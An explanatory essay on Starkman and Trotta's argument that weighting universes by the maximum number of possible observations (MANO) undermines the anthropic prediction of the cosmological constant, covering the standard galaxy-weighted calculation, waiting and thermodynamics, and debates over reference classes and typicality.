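# Starkman and Trotta's argument that anthropic reasoning cannot predict the cosmological constant

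## What is the anthropic prediction of the cosmological constant, and who disputed it?

The cosmological constant, Λ, is the energy density of empty space, and it makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. Its measured value is far smaller than particle physics would lead one to expect. A well-known anthropic explanation starts from the fact that observers can only find conditions that permit observers. Perhaps Λ differs from universe to universe, and nobody exists to measure it where it is large. In 2006 the physicists Glenn Starkman and Roberto Trotta disputed the numerical form of this explanation in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Λ*. The usual calculation weights each universe by the number of galaxies it contains. Starkman and Trotta instead used the number of observations that anyone could ever make in it, and the chance of finding a Λ at least as large as ours fell to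 about one in 100,000. They claimed only that their weighting was no worse than the usual one, and concluded that anthropic reasoning cannot explain the value of Λ.

Starkman and Trotta made this argument, though some readers may have seen it attributed to the economist Robin Hanson. Scott Aaronson mentions in *The array size of the universe* that Hanson recommended a paper on predicting Λ to blog readers, but that was a different paper, by Bousso, Harnik, Kribs and Perez. Starkman and Trotta kept the usual prior (the assumption about how common each value of Λ is before anyone counts observers) and changed only the weights, so their argument is not about priors.

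### The cosmological constant problem

Λ makes up about 70% of the mass and energy in the universe. The most popular explanation is that it comes from the energy quantum fields have even in empty space. According to Koberinski, Falck and Smeenk (2023), in *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, the naive calculation of that energy gives a value 10^120 times too large.

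That figure assumes the theory holds up to enormous energies. In *Living in the Multiverse*, Weinberg (2005) counted only known fields at energies that physicists understand well, and the result still exceeded the observational limit by a factor of 10⁵⁶. *TASI Lectures on the Cosmological Constant* (2007) gives a gap of at least 60 orders of magnitude for several known contributions. Some other term could cancel these contributions, but in Weinberg's calculation the cancellation would have to be exact to 56 decimal places, and nobody has found a principle that would cause it.

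Until the late 1990s, almost everyone supposed that such a principle existed and made Λ exactly zero, according to *On likely values of the cosmological constant*. Then observations of distant supernovae showed that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. The energy density of empty space turned out to be about 2.3 times the present density of matter, which a principle that makes Λ zero cannot explain. It is also odd that the two densities are so similar today. Matter thins out as the universe expands while Λ stays constant, so the two are comparable for only a short stretch of cosmic history, and we happen to live in it.

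### From a limit to a probability

Steven Weinberg had proposed a different kind of answer in 1987. His argument assumes a multiverse, a collection of universes (or of distant regions of one universe) in which Λ takes different values. Galaxies form because regions that start out slightly denser than average pull in the matter around them. This process mostly stops once Λ outweighs matter. If that happens before any galaxies form, none ever will, and presumably there will be no planets or observers either. So an observer should expect Λ to be no larger than roughly the density of matter when the first galaxies formed. *Anthropic prediction for Λ and the Q catastrophe* (Garriga and Vilenkin, 2005) puts this limit at about 500 times the present matter density. Negative values of Λ are limited to a magnitude of about the present matter density, because a universe with a more negative Λ would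 collapse before life had time to evolve.

A ceiling of 500 is much better than a discrepancy of 120 orders of magnitude, but it is still about two hundred times the measured value. Even before the supernova results, Martel, Shapiro and Weinberg pointed out in *Likely Values of the Cosmological Constant* (1998) that astronomers had already seen galaxies that formed when matter was at least 125 times denser than it is now, and had ruled out a Λ that large. They proposed asking which Λ a typical astronomer would measure, rather than which Λ would allow the earliest galaxies to form.

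Vilenkin, in *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology* (1995), had suggested the same step under the name "principle of mediocrity": think of our civilization as one picked at random from all the civilizations in all the universes. He expected on this basis that Λ would be appreciable, though he did not work out a detailed distribution. George Efstathiou did so numerically in the same year (with some errors, according to Martel and colleagues, who then derived one analytically). All these calculations have the same form:

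probability of observing Λ ∝ prior(Λ) × selection weight(Λ)

The prior is the distribution of Λ across the multiverse before accounting for observers. The selection weight is the factor that makes a universe count for more or less because of its observers. The sign ∝ means that the results must be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to one. If universes with value A are three times as common as universes with value B, but each B universe contains six times as many observers, then a random observer is twice as likely to find B. Starkman and Trotta write the same relation as f_obs = f × f_sel, and all the distinctive points in their paper concern f_sel.

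### Why the prior is flat and why galaxies stand in for observers

Nobody knows the prior, so the usual calculation relies on a general argument that it should be nearly constant over the values of Λ that allow galaxies. Garriga and Vilenkin estimate that these values occupy between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹²⁰ of the range that particle physics would permit. A smooth prior that changes over the full range will hardly change over so small a part of it. Its nearly constant value then cancels when one divides by the total, so the prediction depends only on the weight.

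The anthropic prediction assumes that zero is not a special value of the cosmological constant, Λ. Martel and colleagues defend this assumption by comparing Λ to the temperature of Antarctic ice. The distribution of ice temperatures must vanish at absolute zero and at the melting point, but nobody would expect it to behave unusually at zero Fahrenheit, which has no physical significance for ice. Similarly, known physics attaches no significance to Λ = 0, where large positive and negative contributions happen to cancel.

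The obvious alternative to a flat prior is a logarithmic one, which gives every order of magnitude of Λ the same probability. Garriga and Vilenkin (2007), in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse*, reject it because a smaller Λ requires a finer cancellation and so ought to be less probable. They add that the prior can in principle be calculated from a theory of the multiverse, and that it is flat in some models. This gives the flat prior some support, though other models may give a different one. Starkman and Trotta have doubts about the notion of a probability distribution over universes, but they set those aside and accept the flat prior.

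The weight can be estimated even though nobody can count the observers in our own universe, let alone in another. Λ does not directly affect the chemistry of life, and once a clump of matter has collapsed under its own gravity, it evolves almost as if Λ were not there. The number of astronomers per unit of galactic mass should therefore be about the same in every universe that differs from ours only in Λ. Only ratios matter, so this unknown number cancels too. The weight then depends only on the fraction of matter that ends up in galaxies large enough to keep the heavy elements made by the first stars.

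Starkman and Trotta raise two doubts about using galaxies in this way. The number of galaxies changes with time, so one has to choose when to count them, and the count doesn't distinguish between a galaxy that lasts a billion years and one that lasts trillions. The second doubt is more serious. The first matters less for the calculations described here because they use all the matter that will ever collapse.

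### The standard calculation

Garriga and Vilenkin give the resulting distribution for positive Λ in closed form:

P(Λ) = (√π/Λ₁) erfc[(Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3)]

Here erfc is the complementary error function, which measures how much of a bell curve lies beyond a given point. It equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0. The function appears because the density fluctuations of the early universe follow a bell curve, and a region collapses only if its excess density passes a threshold. That threshold grows as the cube root of Λ, which is why the formula has a power of 1/3. Λ₁ depends on the density of matter and on how uneven matter was on the scale of a galaxy. Using the observed values, Λ₁ is about three times the measured Λ.

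How ordinary is our value on this curve? Write u for (Λ/Λ₁)^(1/3). Integrating from zero, the probability of a value below Λ is

√π u³ erfc(u) + 1 − (1 + u²) e^(−u²)

The observed Λ is a third of Λ₁, so u is about 0.693. The erfc term comes to 0.193 and the rest to 0.084, so the probability of a Λ below the observed value is roughly 28%, and the probability of one above it is 72%. We did this integration ourselves; it is not Garriga and Vilenkin's. The median is about 2.6 times the observed value, so our Λ would be somewhat below the middle, which would be unsurprising. The 72% can be compared with Starkman and Trotta's one in 100,000, since both are the probability of a Λ at least as large as ours.

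The 28% should not be taken too precisely. Martel and colleagues had found a 12% probability of a Λ as small as ours. Weinberg redid the calculation in 2005 with better data and got 15.6%, with a median nearly six times the observed value. When he lowered the smallest size of region that he counted from 2 megaparsecs to 1 (a megaparsec is about three million light years), the probability dropped to 7.2%, which is still not low enough to reject the theory. The observed Λ is on the low side in each version, and how low depends on astrophysics that Weinberg said needed to be better understood.

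### Typicality and the reference class

The calculation assumes typicality, which means treating us as a random draw from a set of observers or observations called the reference class. Philosophers have two rules for this kind of reasoning, which lead to different conclusions from the fact that you exist. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is to reason as if you were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. The self-indication assumption (SIA) is to give more probability, other things equal, to hypotheses on which more observers exist.

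An example that Garriga and Vilenkin discuss, here with made-up numbers, shows how these are related. On one theory, humans are the only intelligent beings in the Solar System. On another, there are also nine Jovians, inhabitants of Jupiter, for every human. You are undecided between the theories, and then you notice that you are human.

- Take all intelligent beings in the Solar System as the reference class and use SSA alone. Being human was certain if there are no Jovians and had a probability of one in ten if there are, so you should now be about 91% confident that Jupiter is empty.
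- Add SIA. The theory with Jovians has ten times as many observers, so it starts with a tenfold advantage. This exactly offsets the one in ten, and you are back at 50%.
- Go back to SSA alone, but take only humans as the reference class. Being human was then certain on both theories, and you again stay at 50%.

In the calculation for Λ, the reference class is human-like observers who measure Λ in universes otherwise like ours. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is enough to derive the probability curve for Λ, because the theory places all these observers in one multiverse. The self-indication assumption (SIA) would matter for choosing between that theory and a rival with fewer observers. In terms of reference classes, Starkman and Trotta replaced a class of observers with a class of possible observations.

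### Smolin's objection

In *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic principle*, Lee Smolin separates Weinberg's 1987 limit on Λ from the later probabilistic argument and says that the limit has nothing to do with life. Galaxies are plentiful, and a large Λ would have prevented them from forming, so Λ is not large. This reasoning doesn't require the reasoner to be alive or to believe in other universes. If Λ had turned out to be far above the limit, physicists would have looked for a mistake in their account of how galaxies form rather than rejected the multiverse.

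Smolin seems right about the inference, but it is less clear that this refutes the multiverse explanation. We can infer from the existence of galaxies that Λ is small, but not why, whereas a multiverse would at least give a reason why any observer finds it small. Still, the limit does not test the multiverse, and proponents more or less concede this. Vilenkin writes in *The Principle of Mediocrity* (2011) that the bare anthropic principle is guaranteed to be true and so is not much use for testing a theory.

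The probabilistic version made the anthropic argument falsifiable. Martel and colleagues said in advance that if Λ was more than two orders of magnitude below the average, their argument would fail to explain why it was so small. According to Weinberg, the editor of the *Astrophysical Journal* disliked anthropic papers, so the three had to present theirs as a possible case against the anthropic explanation. The supernova measurements then gave a value within the acceptable range. Bousso (2006), in *Precision cosmology and the landscape*, took the discovery of a non-zero Λ as strong evidence that vacuum energy varies from region to region.

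The addition depends entirely on typicality, and Smolin raises a further objection to it. If the size of the primordial density fluctuations, Q, also varies between universes, the probability of a Λ as small as ours drops from around 10% to around one in ten thousand, because galaxies form earlier in universes with larger fluctuations, so they can form even if Λ is much larger. Garriga and Vilenkin reply that the distribution of the ratio Λ/Q³ does not change, and that our value of this ratio is quite ordinary. This preserves a prediction of the ratio rather than of Λ alone, and the value of Q then needs a separate explanation.

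That reply does not address Starkman and Trotta's argument, since they hold Q and every other constant fixed and still get a drastically different answer. They dispute the probabilities more than the limit. In *Cosmologists expose flaws in anthropic reasoning* (2006), Starkman told PhysOrg.com that physicists might, with great caution, agree on what makes life impossible, but should distrust any argument about what life makes more probable.

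## How does counting possible observations change the answer?

Starkman and Trotta call their weight MANO, for "maximum allowed number of observations". They reason that if one value of Λ allows more observations than another, a larger share of all measurements will find that value. MANO covers the whole life of a universe, so it avoids both of their objections to counting galaxies.

Starkman and Trotta compare universes that differ only in Λ. All of them have the same matter, radiation and density fluctuations as ours at the early time when matter and radiation were equally dense. R is the value of Λ in another universe divided by its value in ours, and they calculate the probability that an observer finds an R of at least 1. They leave out negative values of Λ. Including them could only lower this probability, so they treat their results as upper limits.

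### Collect everything, then wait

MANO is the number of observers multiplied by the number of observations each could make. Nobody can calculate the number of observers, so Starkman and Trotta assume that observers, which may be whole civilizations whose members act together, are too rare ever to compete for resources. The density of observers then cancels if it is the same for every Λ, as the number of astronomers per unit of galactic mass did in the standard calculation. A larger Λ means fewer galaxies and presumably fewer observers, but allowing for this would make R ≥ 1 even less probable.

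A single observer can do only a limited amount, because observing takes energy and the supply is finite in an accelerating universe, where the expansion carries distant matter out of reach. Starkman had already worked out the limit with the physicist Lawrence Krauss in *Universal Limits on Computation*, which imagines a civilization that sends out self-replicating machines in every direction at almost the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. Machines that go more than halfway to the horizon can no longer send anything back, so only an eighth of the volume is usable. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, which reduces its energy by another factor of eight on average. The civilization ends up with 1/64 of the energy now inside its horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules in our universe. MANO leaves out constant factors like 1/64,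 because only the way the total changes with Λ matters.

The observer can make more observations with this energy by waiting until the temperature falls. Each observation is a physical process that uses at least roughly kT of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Similarly, in computing, a machine close to the theoretical limit could perform thirty times as many irreversible operations per joule at 10 kelvin as at room temperature (Garrett 2026, *Slysh haloes*).

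A universe with a positive Λ cools as it expands, but it never reaches absolute zero. Its horizon gives off a very faint thermal radiation, and the temperature of that radiation, the de Sitter temperature, is as cold as the universe gets. It is proportional to the square root of Λ. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put it at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin for our universe and estimate that the cosmic background radiation will cool to it in about 1.4 trillion years. A refrigerator could make some part of the universe colder still, but running it would use more energy than it saved. So the most observations that one observer can make is

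N_max = E_max / kT

where E_max is all the energy it can ever collect and T is the de Sitter temperature. Starkman and Trotta use N_max as the selection weight.

### How the weight depends on Λ

When R is small, the weight is proportional to 1/R. The distance to the horizon is proportional to Λ^(−1/2), so the volume inside it is proportional to Λ^(−3/2). The density of matter when Λ takes over is proportional to Λ. The reachable energy is the product of this volume and density, so it is proportional to R^(−1/2). The factor 1/T is also proportional to R^(−1/2), and multiplying it by the energy gives the 1/R weight.

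When R is large, Λ starts to dominate the universe's expansion long before observers arise, and by then the expansion has carried most of the matter they might have collected out of reach. The weight is then proportional to (a₀/a)³/R², where a is how far the universe has expanded by the time observers arise and a₀ is how far ours has expanded today. Since a grows exponentially with the square root of R, the weight falls faster than any power of R.

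In between, the formula needs numerical integration. Take a universe with R = 0.01 in which observers arise after 13.7 billion years, as they did here. By our calculation, they can reach about 190 times as much matter as we can, because acceleration has put much of our universe's matter beyond our reach. The de Sitter temperature there is a tenth of ours. That universe therefore gets about 1,900 times the weight of ours, even though an astronomer who only counted galaxies would find the two much the same.

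### The total is infinite without a smallest Λ

With a flat prior and a weight of 1/R, the total weight diverges logarithmically as R approaches zero. Each factor of ten in R contributes the same amount, so values between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ count for about as much as those between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and there are infinitely many such steps down to zero. Probabilities are calculated by dividing by this infinite total, so if Λ could take any positive value, the probability of R ≥ 1 would be exactly zero.

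Starkman and Trotta therefore need a lowest value, R_min, and they take one from string theory. Estimates put the number of possible vacuum states in string theory at around 10⁵⁰⁰. If their energies are spread over the natural range of particle physics, the smallest positive one might be around 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of that range. Our Λ is around 10⁻¹²³ on the same scale, so R_min is 10⁻³⁷⁷. They then find these probabilities of R ≥ 1:

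- 9 × 10⁻⁶ if observers arise at the present age of our universe
- 5 × 10⁻⁴ if they arise at a tenth of that age
- 4 × 10⁻¹² if they arise at ten times that age

The probability falls when observers arrive late because a universe with a large Λ has less left for them to collect. We integrated the same formulas and got about 6 × 10⁻⁴ for a tenth of the present age, 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the present age, and about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ for ten times the present age. We do not know why the published figure for the last case is so much larger, but the difference does not affect the argument because both numbers are negligible.

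The figure of one in 100,000 comes from multiplying two numbers. By our calculation, each factor of ten in R far below our value has about 300 times the combined weight of all universes with R ≥ 1. There are 377 such factors between our Λ and the cut-off, and 300 × 377 is about 113,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the cut-off's exponent, which comes from a rough count of string vacua.

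How much would a different cut-off change it? We kept everything else the same, with observers arising at the present age of our universe, and varied R_min:

| Lowest value of R | Probability of R ≥ 1 (our calculation) |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.6% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.06% |
| 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.005% |
| 10⁻³⁷⁷ | 0.0009% |

The disagreement with the standard calculation is therefore robust, even though the figure of one in 100,000 isn't. If no universe had a Λ less than a thousandth of ours, MANO would still give 0.6%, compared with 72% from the galaxy weighting.

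We included 10⁻⁶⁶ because there is a physical reason to doubt the range below it. The time a universe takes to cool to its de Sitter temperature grows roughly as R^(−1/2), so near R_min an observer would have to store its energy for more than 10¹⁹⁸ years. Mersini-Houghton and Adams (2008), in *Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ*, give a proton lifetime of between 10³³ and 10⁴⁵ years and say that even the largest black holes evaporate within about 10⁹² years. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman raise a similar problem. They argue that no civilization can sleep indefinitely, because it would need an alarm clock and every alarm clock eventually breaks.

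Suppose protons last for 10⁴⁵ years and nothing can store energy for longer. Then the weight stops growing once R falls below about 10⁻⁶⁶, and the probability of R ≥ 1 rises from about one in 100,000 to about one in 20,000. So the decay of matter is a good objection to how the calculation weights the most extreme universes, but it doesn't restore the usual prediction.

### What if waiting gained nothing?

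The temperature factor matters much more than the cut-off. We dropped the temperature factor and weighted each universe only by the energy an observer can reach. The weight then varies as R^(−1/2) for small R, which has a finite total, so no lower cut-off on R is needed. The probability that R ≥ 1 is then about 5%.

A probability of 5% is still far below 72%, and it puts our Λ on the high side of what a typical observer would find. But few people would reject a theory because of a 5% result, and Weinberg accepted a similarly surprising 7.2% for a Λ on the low side. The probability falls from one in 20 to one in 100,000 only if we assume that observers can make more observations by waiting for the universe to cool.

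Sandberg and colleagues had relied on a similar gain to explain why we see no aliens. They suggested that advanced civilizations may be dormant because each joule will power about 10³⁰ times as much computation once the universe has cooled. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this argument gets the thermodynamics wrong. Their objection bears on MANO's temperature factor, though they do not discuss MANO.

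Their main point is that computation uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, rather than energy as such. A computer that makes errors has to erase them, and the disorder this creates must go somewhere. Sandberg and colleagues assumed that it must go into the cosmic background radiation, which can absorb more disorder per unit of energy when it is colder. But the present universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium, such as hot bodies next to cold ones. A civilization can put the disorder there instead, using one bit of negentropy for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the background radiation. Hanson writes in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that negentropy you already have can be used "without any penalty for early withdrawal".

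According to Bennett and colleagues, waiting gains nothing until a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a common temperature. After that, the only useful temperature difference is between the matter and the sky, which they model as a warm reservoir next to a slowly cooling background. A civilization that uses every small temperature difference as it appears gets almost nothing after its first round of erasures, while one that waits for the final temperature T gets a number of erasures proportional to 1/T, the same factor as in MANO.

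They doubt that even this would hold in the real universe. Once matter and background differ in temperature, a civilization could enclose some of the background radiation in a box and use it as another reservoir. As long as it had more matter to build boxes with, it would again have no reason to wait. They also mention that heat exchange with the background would become ever slower, that insulation has limits and that atoms have a finite size. They conclude that it is unclear whether a civilization would still have an incentive to wait in a more realistic cosmological model. Garrett still described the question as disputed in 2026.

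Starkman and Trotta's observer has already gathered all the matter it can reach, so it meets the first of the two conditions. MANO is an upper bound on the number of observations such an observer could make, and the simple model supports that bound. But the probability of observing some value of Λ ought to depend on how many observations people make, not on how many they could have made with perfect patience. If civilizations do most of their observing early, using the order already present in matter, then the number of observations depends on how much matter they can reach and hardly at all on the final temperature, which is close to the weighting that gave 5%.

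### The defence of MANO

In their conference paper *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, Trotta and Starkman anticipated part of this problem. They agree that a civilization would be stupid to spend all its energy on measuring Λ, but reply that it doesn't have to. If every civilization makes the same fixed fraction of the observations it could make, such as one in a billion, the weights all shrink by the same factor and the probabilities don't change.

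Assuming that civilizations make only a fraction of their possible observations answers the complaint that the maximum is absurdly large, but the fraction has to be the same for every Λ. A civilization that uses its resources early would make a smaller fraction of its possible observations in a universe with a smaller Λ, because it would have gained more there by waiting. Trotta and Starkman explicitly assume that civilizations make no observations until the universe reaches the de Sitter temperature, and then spend a constant fraction of their energy on observing. They justify this timing only by calling it "perfectly reasonable", and they say that observing once and never again may be perfectly reasonable too.

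Trotta and Starkman explain why a civilization would observe Λ more than once. They say "observing" should be understood broadly, since they have counted thermodynamic processes of any kind. Looking up the value in a permanent record counts, and so does telling it to one's descendants, so a civilization would find it hard to stop observing Λ. It would also have a practical reason to keep measuring. If the energy density of empty space ever fell, the de Sitter temperature would fall too, and a civilization that noticed could make its remaining energy last longer.

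The broad definition makes repeated observation more believable, but it also moves MANO somewhat away from the original anthropic question of what value of Λ an astronomer should expect to measure. Trotta and Starkman can accept this because they need MANO only to be as reasonable as counting galaxies. They think that if two reasonable weights give 72% and 0.0009%, and we have no basis for choosing between them, neither number is a prediction.

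Mersini-Houghton and Adams, who cite Starkman and Trotta's paper, get an even more extreme result without any waiting. They imagine looking at a universe at a random moment in its whole history. Any universe with a positive Λ has observers for a finite time and is then empty forever, so the chance of finding an observer at a random moment is zero. They conclude that anthropic reasoning predicts a Λ of exactly zero. This argument seems weaker than MANO, which counts only observations that somebody could make, because it penalizes a universe for the time when nobody is there to make one.

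### Crowded universes

All of this assumes that observers are rare. If they are common, each one gets only its share of the matter, and a smaller Λ no longer brings it more energy. Starkman and Trotta think it is far from clear that this weakens the preference for small Λ. They expect competitors to waste much of their energy in wars until only one remains, and to use up resources quickly while they have rivals. The number of observations would then depend on the psychology and politics of civilizations that we know nothing about. They conclude that anthropic predictions are even less reliable if observers are common.

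Trotta and Starkman mention the possibility that all civilizations agree to use only their local resources, but they don't calculate the result. We calculated it by multiplying Garriga and Vilenkin's distribution for galaxies by the temperature factor 1/T. This keeps the whole gain from waiting and removes only the extra matter that a rare observer could collect from other galaxies. The probability of R ≥ 1 is then about 36%, which would make our Λ quite ordinary.

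Trotta and Starkman would rightly object that peaceful sharing is a strong assumption that nobody can test. The assumption that observers are rare is just as hard to test, and the figure of one in 100,000 depends on it. The weight rises as 1/R only with both the extra matter and the gain from waiting. If either is missing, the total is finite and our value of Λ is no longer wildly improbable.

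## Is there a correct class of observers to count?

If observers are rare and patient, the probability that Λ is at least as large as the value we observe is 72% when weighted by the number of galaxies and about one in 100,000 when weighted by the number of possible observations. Starkman and Trotta consider the two weights equally reasonable and say that neither fundamental physics nor probability theory gives a reason to prefer one. They infer that anthropic reasoning does not explain Λ, and probably not anything else.

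Each step of this argument could fail. The gap narrows to 72% against 5% if observers gain nothing by waiting. Two weights could both be correct if they answer different questions. Some rule of reasoning might pick out the right class of observers, and Starkman and Trotta say only that no known weight is clearly free of paradox. Most of the published replies are attempts to find such a rule. The last step generalizes from a single constant, and Starkman and Trotta offer it as an expectation.

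### Observers who know what we know

Garriga and Vilenkin cite Starkman and Trotta among the critics they are answering, though they do not discuss MANO. They think the ideal reference class has a precise definition: it contains every observer who has exactly the same information as you. In the multiverse they assume, there are infinitely many such observers, and nothing distinguishes them before a measurement. Afterwards they fall into groups with different results, and the probability of a result is the fraction of the class that got it. (Fractions of an infinite class depend on how one takes the limit, a separate unsolved problem that they set aside.)

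Nobody can calculate with this class, so they substitute wider ones. To predict the sum of the neutrino masses, for example, one could count all human-like observers who measured the same values as we did for every other constant. This leaves out information that may matter. They still recommend treating yourself as typical of the wider class until you can calculate with the missing information, because more observers who bet this way will win than lose.

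The ideal class seems to exclude almost everything that MANO counts. An observer who has spent a trillion years waiting for the universe to cool does not have the same information as an astronomer in 1997. Only civilizations at our stage belong in the class, and their number should vary with Λ roughly as the number of galaxies does. This is our inference, but Starkman and Trotta's wider class for Λ supports it. That class requires independent measurements, so looking up an old record would not count.

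Azhar (2014), in *Prediction and typicality in multiverse cosmology*, objects that nobody can translate "everything we know" into physical conditions. Any real calculation uses a rough description of us, and we may not be typical of the observers who fit it. For example, if two kinds of particle could make up dark matter, one line of reasoning predicts that they contribute about equally, because an even split is the most probable. But in his model, a split of about 97 to 3 can be a hundredth as probable as an even one, so someone who doubts that we see typical values could expect one kind to dominate.

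### The astronomer and the citizens

Garriga and Vilenkin also argue that two classes of observers can give different probabilities without contradiction. Suppose there are equal numbers of large and small civilizations, with nine ordinary citizens in each large civilization and one in each small civilization. (We chose these numbers to illustrate their formula.) Nobody knows the size of their own civilization, but an astronomical observation will reveal it. Each civilization has one astronomer, who will make the observation.

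Half of all astronomers live in large civilizations, so an astronomer should assign the result "large" a probability of 50%. Nine out of ten citizens live in large civilizations, so a citizen should assign it 90%. Both are right, because each knows whether they are an astronomer. If the astronomer picks one citizen as a friend and tells him so, his probability drops to 50%, because she was less likely to pick him if their civilization is large.

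This example could be read as a defence of anthropic prediction or as a concession to its critics. It shows that two different probabilities need not be a paradox. But everyone in the example knows their own role, so each person has only one correct answer. We also know our role: we are a young civilization that has only recently measured Λ. This again favours counting civilizations like ours.

However, Garriga and Vilenkin also allow one person to have two probabilities, one for a private bet and one for a bet on behalf of the whole civilization. They say this happens only in the unlikely case where the size of the civilization is unknown and correlated with the result. If "size" means the number of observations that a civilization will ever make, MANO describes exactly that case. So they answer the charge of contradiction, but they seem to give up a single anthropic probability for Λ, whatever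 the bet.

### Are we typical of anything?

All of this assumes that we are typical, which Hartle and Srednicki (2007) question in *Are We Typical?*. The example of humans and Jovians is theirs, and they think it absurd to conclude, without looking, that Jupiter is empty just because we would otherwise be atypical. In their view, the mistake is to multiply a theory's likelihood by H/(H + J), where H is the number of humans and J the number of Jovians. That factor would be right if somebody had drawn one intelligent being at random from the Solar System and found a human, but nobody has done so. They add that it would clearly be wrong to square the factor because both of them are human.

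They use only the fact that our data exist somewhere. Suppose the universe goes through 1,000 cycles, each either red or blue, and nearly every cycle contains observers. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only one is. We see red. Somebody was almost certain to see red on either theory, so by their rule, if we gave each theory a 50% probability before looking, we should still do so afterward.

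This rule would undermine both the galaxy weighting and MANO, because a large enough multiverse is certain to contain someone who measures our value of Λ. But Hartle and Srednicki accept the assumption that the number of observers is proportional to the number of galaxies, if it is clearly stated, as a guess at what a deeper theory would predict.

In *Typicality Defended*, Page (2007) replies that a theory's probabilities for all the things we might observe must add up to one. Suppose one region contains an observer who sees red and 999 others each contain an observer who sees blue. Both observations certainly exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to two. But the probability that *you* see red is 0.1% and the probability that you see blue is 99.9%, which add up to one. Page agrees that no random selection took place but thinks we should calculate as if one had, because otherwise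 every theory of a large enough universe would fit our data perfectly, and the best theory would be that everything possible exists.

Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, finds the same fault with a different argument. He says that Hartle and Srednicki confuse "we exist and see red" with "someone exists and sees red". He calculates that, in the example with 1,000 cycles, seeing red should reduce the probability of the theory with a single red cycle from 50% to 1 in 1,001. This seems right to us, because otherwise no experiment could tell us much about a large universe.

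Garriga and Vilenkin respond to the Jovian problem by adding the self-indication assumption (SIA), which returns the probability that the Jovians exist to 50%. But SIA also leads to the "presumptuous philosopher", who, before looking at any evidence, is a trillion times more confident in a theory with a trillion times as many observers than in its rival.

None of this settles what to count. Page's argument requires a definite set of possible observations, but it works equally well whether these are conscious perceptions, everything a scientific community knows, or complete descriptions of planets. He prefers perceptions, which is closer to MANO than to counting galaxies. Barlow shows that in a multiverse with many universes, a rule like SSA and one like SIA give the same distribution for Λ, proportional to the average number of observers at each value. Starkman and Trotta say we have no unique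 way to choose that number.

### Using everything you know

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, tries to do without a reference class. He thinks the choice of class reflects an ethical judgement, if anything, so it should not affect our beliefs about facts. He proposes conditioning only on the fact that *someone* exists with all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher.

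When SSA and SIA are used together, the choice of reference class doesn't affect the result, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your data. Suppose a theory implies C observers in the class, of whom D have your exact data. SSA gives your data a probability of D/C, and SIA multiplies the theory's prior by C. When the two are multiplied, C cancels and leaves D. Neal's rule gives the same results without either assumption.

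For Λ, Neal compares a multiverse with theories that make a small value likely. In his example, string theory allows 10⁵⁰⁰ sets of physical laws, of which 10¹⁰ permit intelligent life and 10⁶ fit your memories. The rival theory allows only one set of laws, which is known and fits your memories. SSA with intelligent observers as the reference class excludes lifeless universes, so it gives the multiverse odds of 10⁶/10¹⁰, or one in 10,000. Neal's rule gives it odds of 10⁶/10⁵⁰⁰. If the rival's laws are unique but nobody has worked them out, the two theories have about equal odds.

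He concludes that a multiverse in which Λ has no tendency to be near zero could still be true, but that it is an explanation of last resort. Any otherwise acceptable theory that favours a small Λ should be strongly preferred. This counts against the multiverse only if someone finds such a theory.

Neal's rule also seems to exclude MANO, though he doesn't discuss it. In discussing whether civilizations colonize their galaxies, he says that what happens to a species after it reaches our stage is irrelevant to the probability that someone like you exists. The same goes for the number of observations it makes a trillion years later. So if Neal is right, probability theory does give a reason to prefer one weight to another. But Starkman and Trotta's main conclusion would still hold, because the anthropic argument still doesn't explain Λ under his rule.

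The rule works only if the universe is small enough that nobody else is likely to have your exact memories. In an infinite universe someone certainly has them, so the rule can't be used to distinguish between theories. Neal expects that infinity will turn out not to matter, but Garriga and Vilenkin's multiverse is infinite.

The other weakness is that Neal's rule does not avoid the presumptuous philosopher problem, according to Brewer, Lewis and Goodman's *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026). *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) had recommended the rule partly as a way to avoid this problem. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman start with equal probability for every order of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Someone who applies Neal's rule using only the fact that she exists then becomes 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand.

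### How much should we forget?

A further difficulty with using everything we know is that we already know Λ. Friederich (2018), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, considers a dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones, painted on the outside. Each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, even though all the prisoners have different memories. Garriga and Vilenkin's ideal class is therefore too narrow, and Friederich proposes including exactly those observers you could be, given your background information.

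This is a sensible rule for predictions. To explain a value we have already measured, though, we have to pretend not to know it and decide what else to ignore. Friederich says there is probably no single best way to do this. He asks only that we can count the remaining observers and justify our priors.

If we forget too little, the explanation becomes trivial. Maor, Krauss and Starkman (2007), in *Anthropics and Myopics*, joke that the observed Λ is almost certain given the existence of their own paper. If we forget too much, we have to count forms of life that we know nothing about. They let α be the share of intelligent life that resembles us, and γ the probability that life of other kinds finds a Λ in the range we could tolerate. Life like ours finds a Λ in that range by definition, so the probability for life in general is

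α + γ(1 − α)

Starkman and Trotta conclude that a small Λ is probable only if α is near 1, so that most life resembles us, or γ is near 1, so that other life needs the same range. α doesn't have to be very near 1, though, since a value of 0.1 is already enough for a probability of 10%. Nobody knows either number, but if both are one in a thousand, the probability is only 0.2%.

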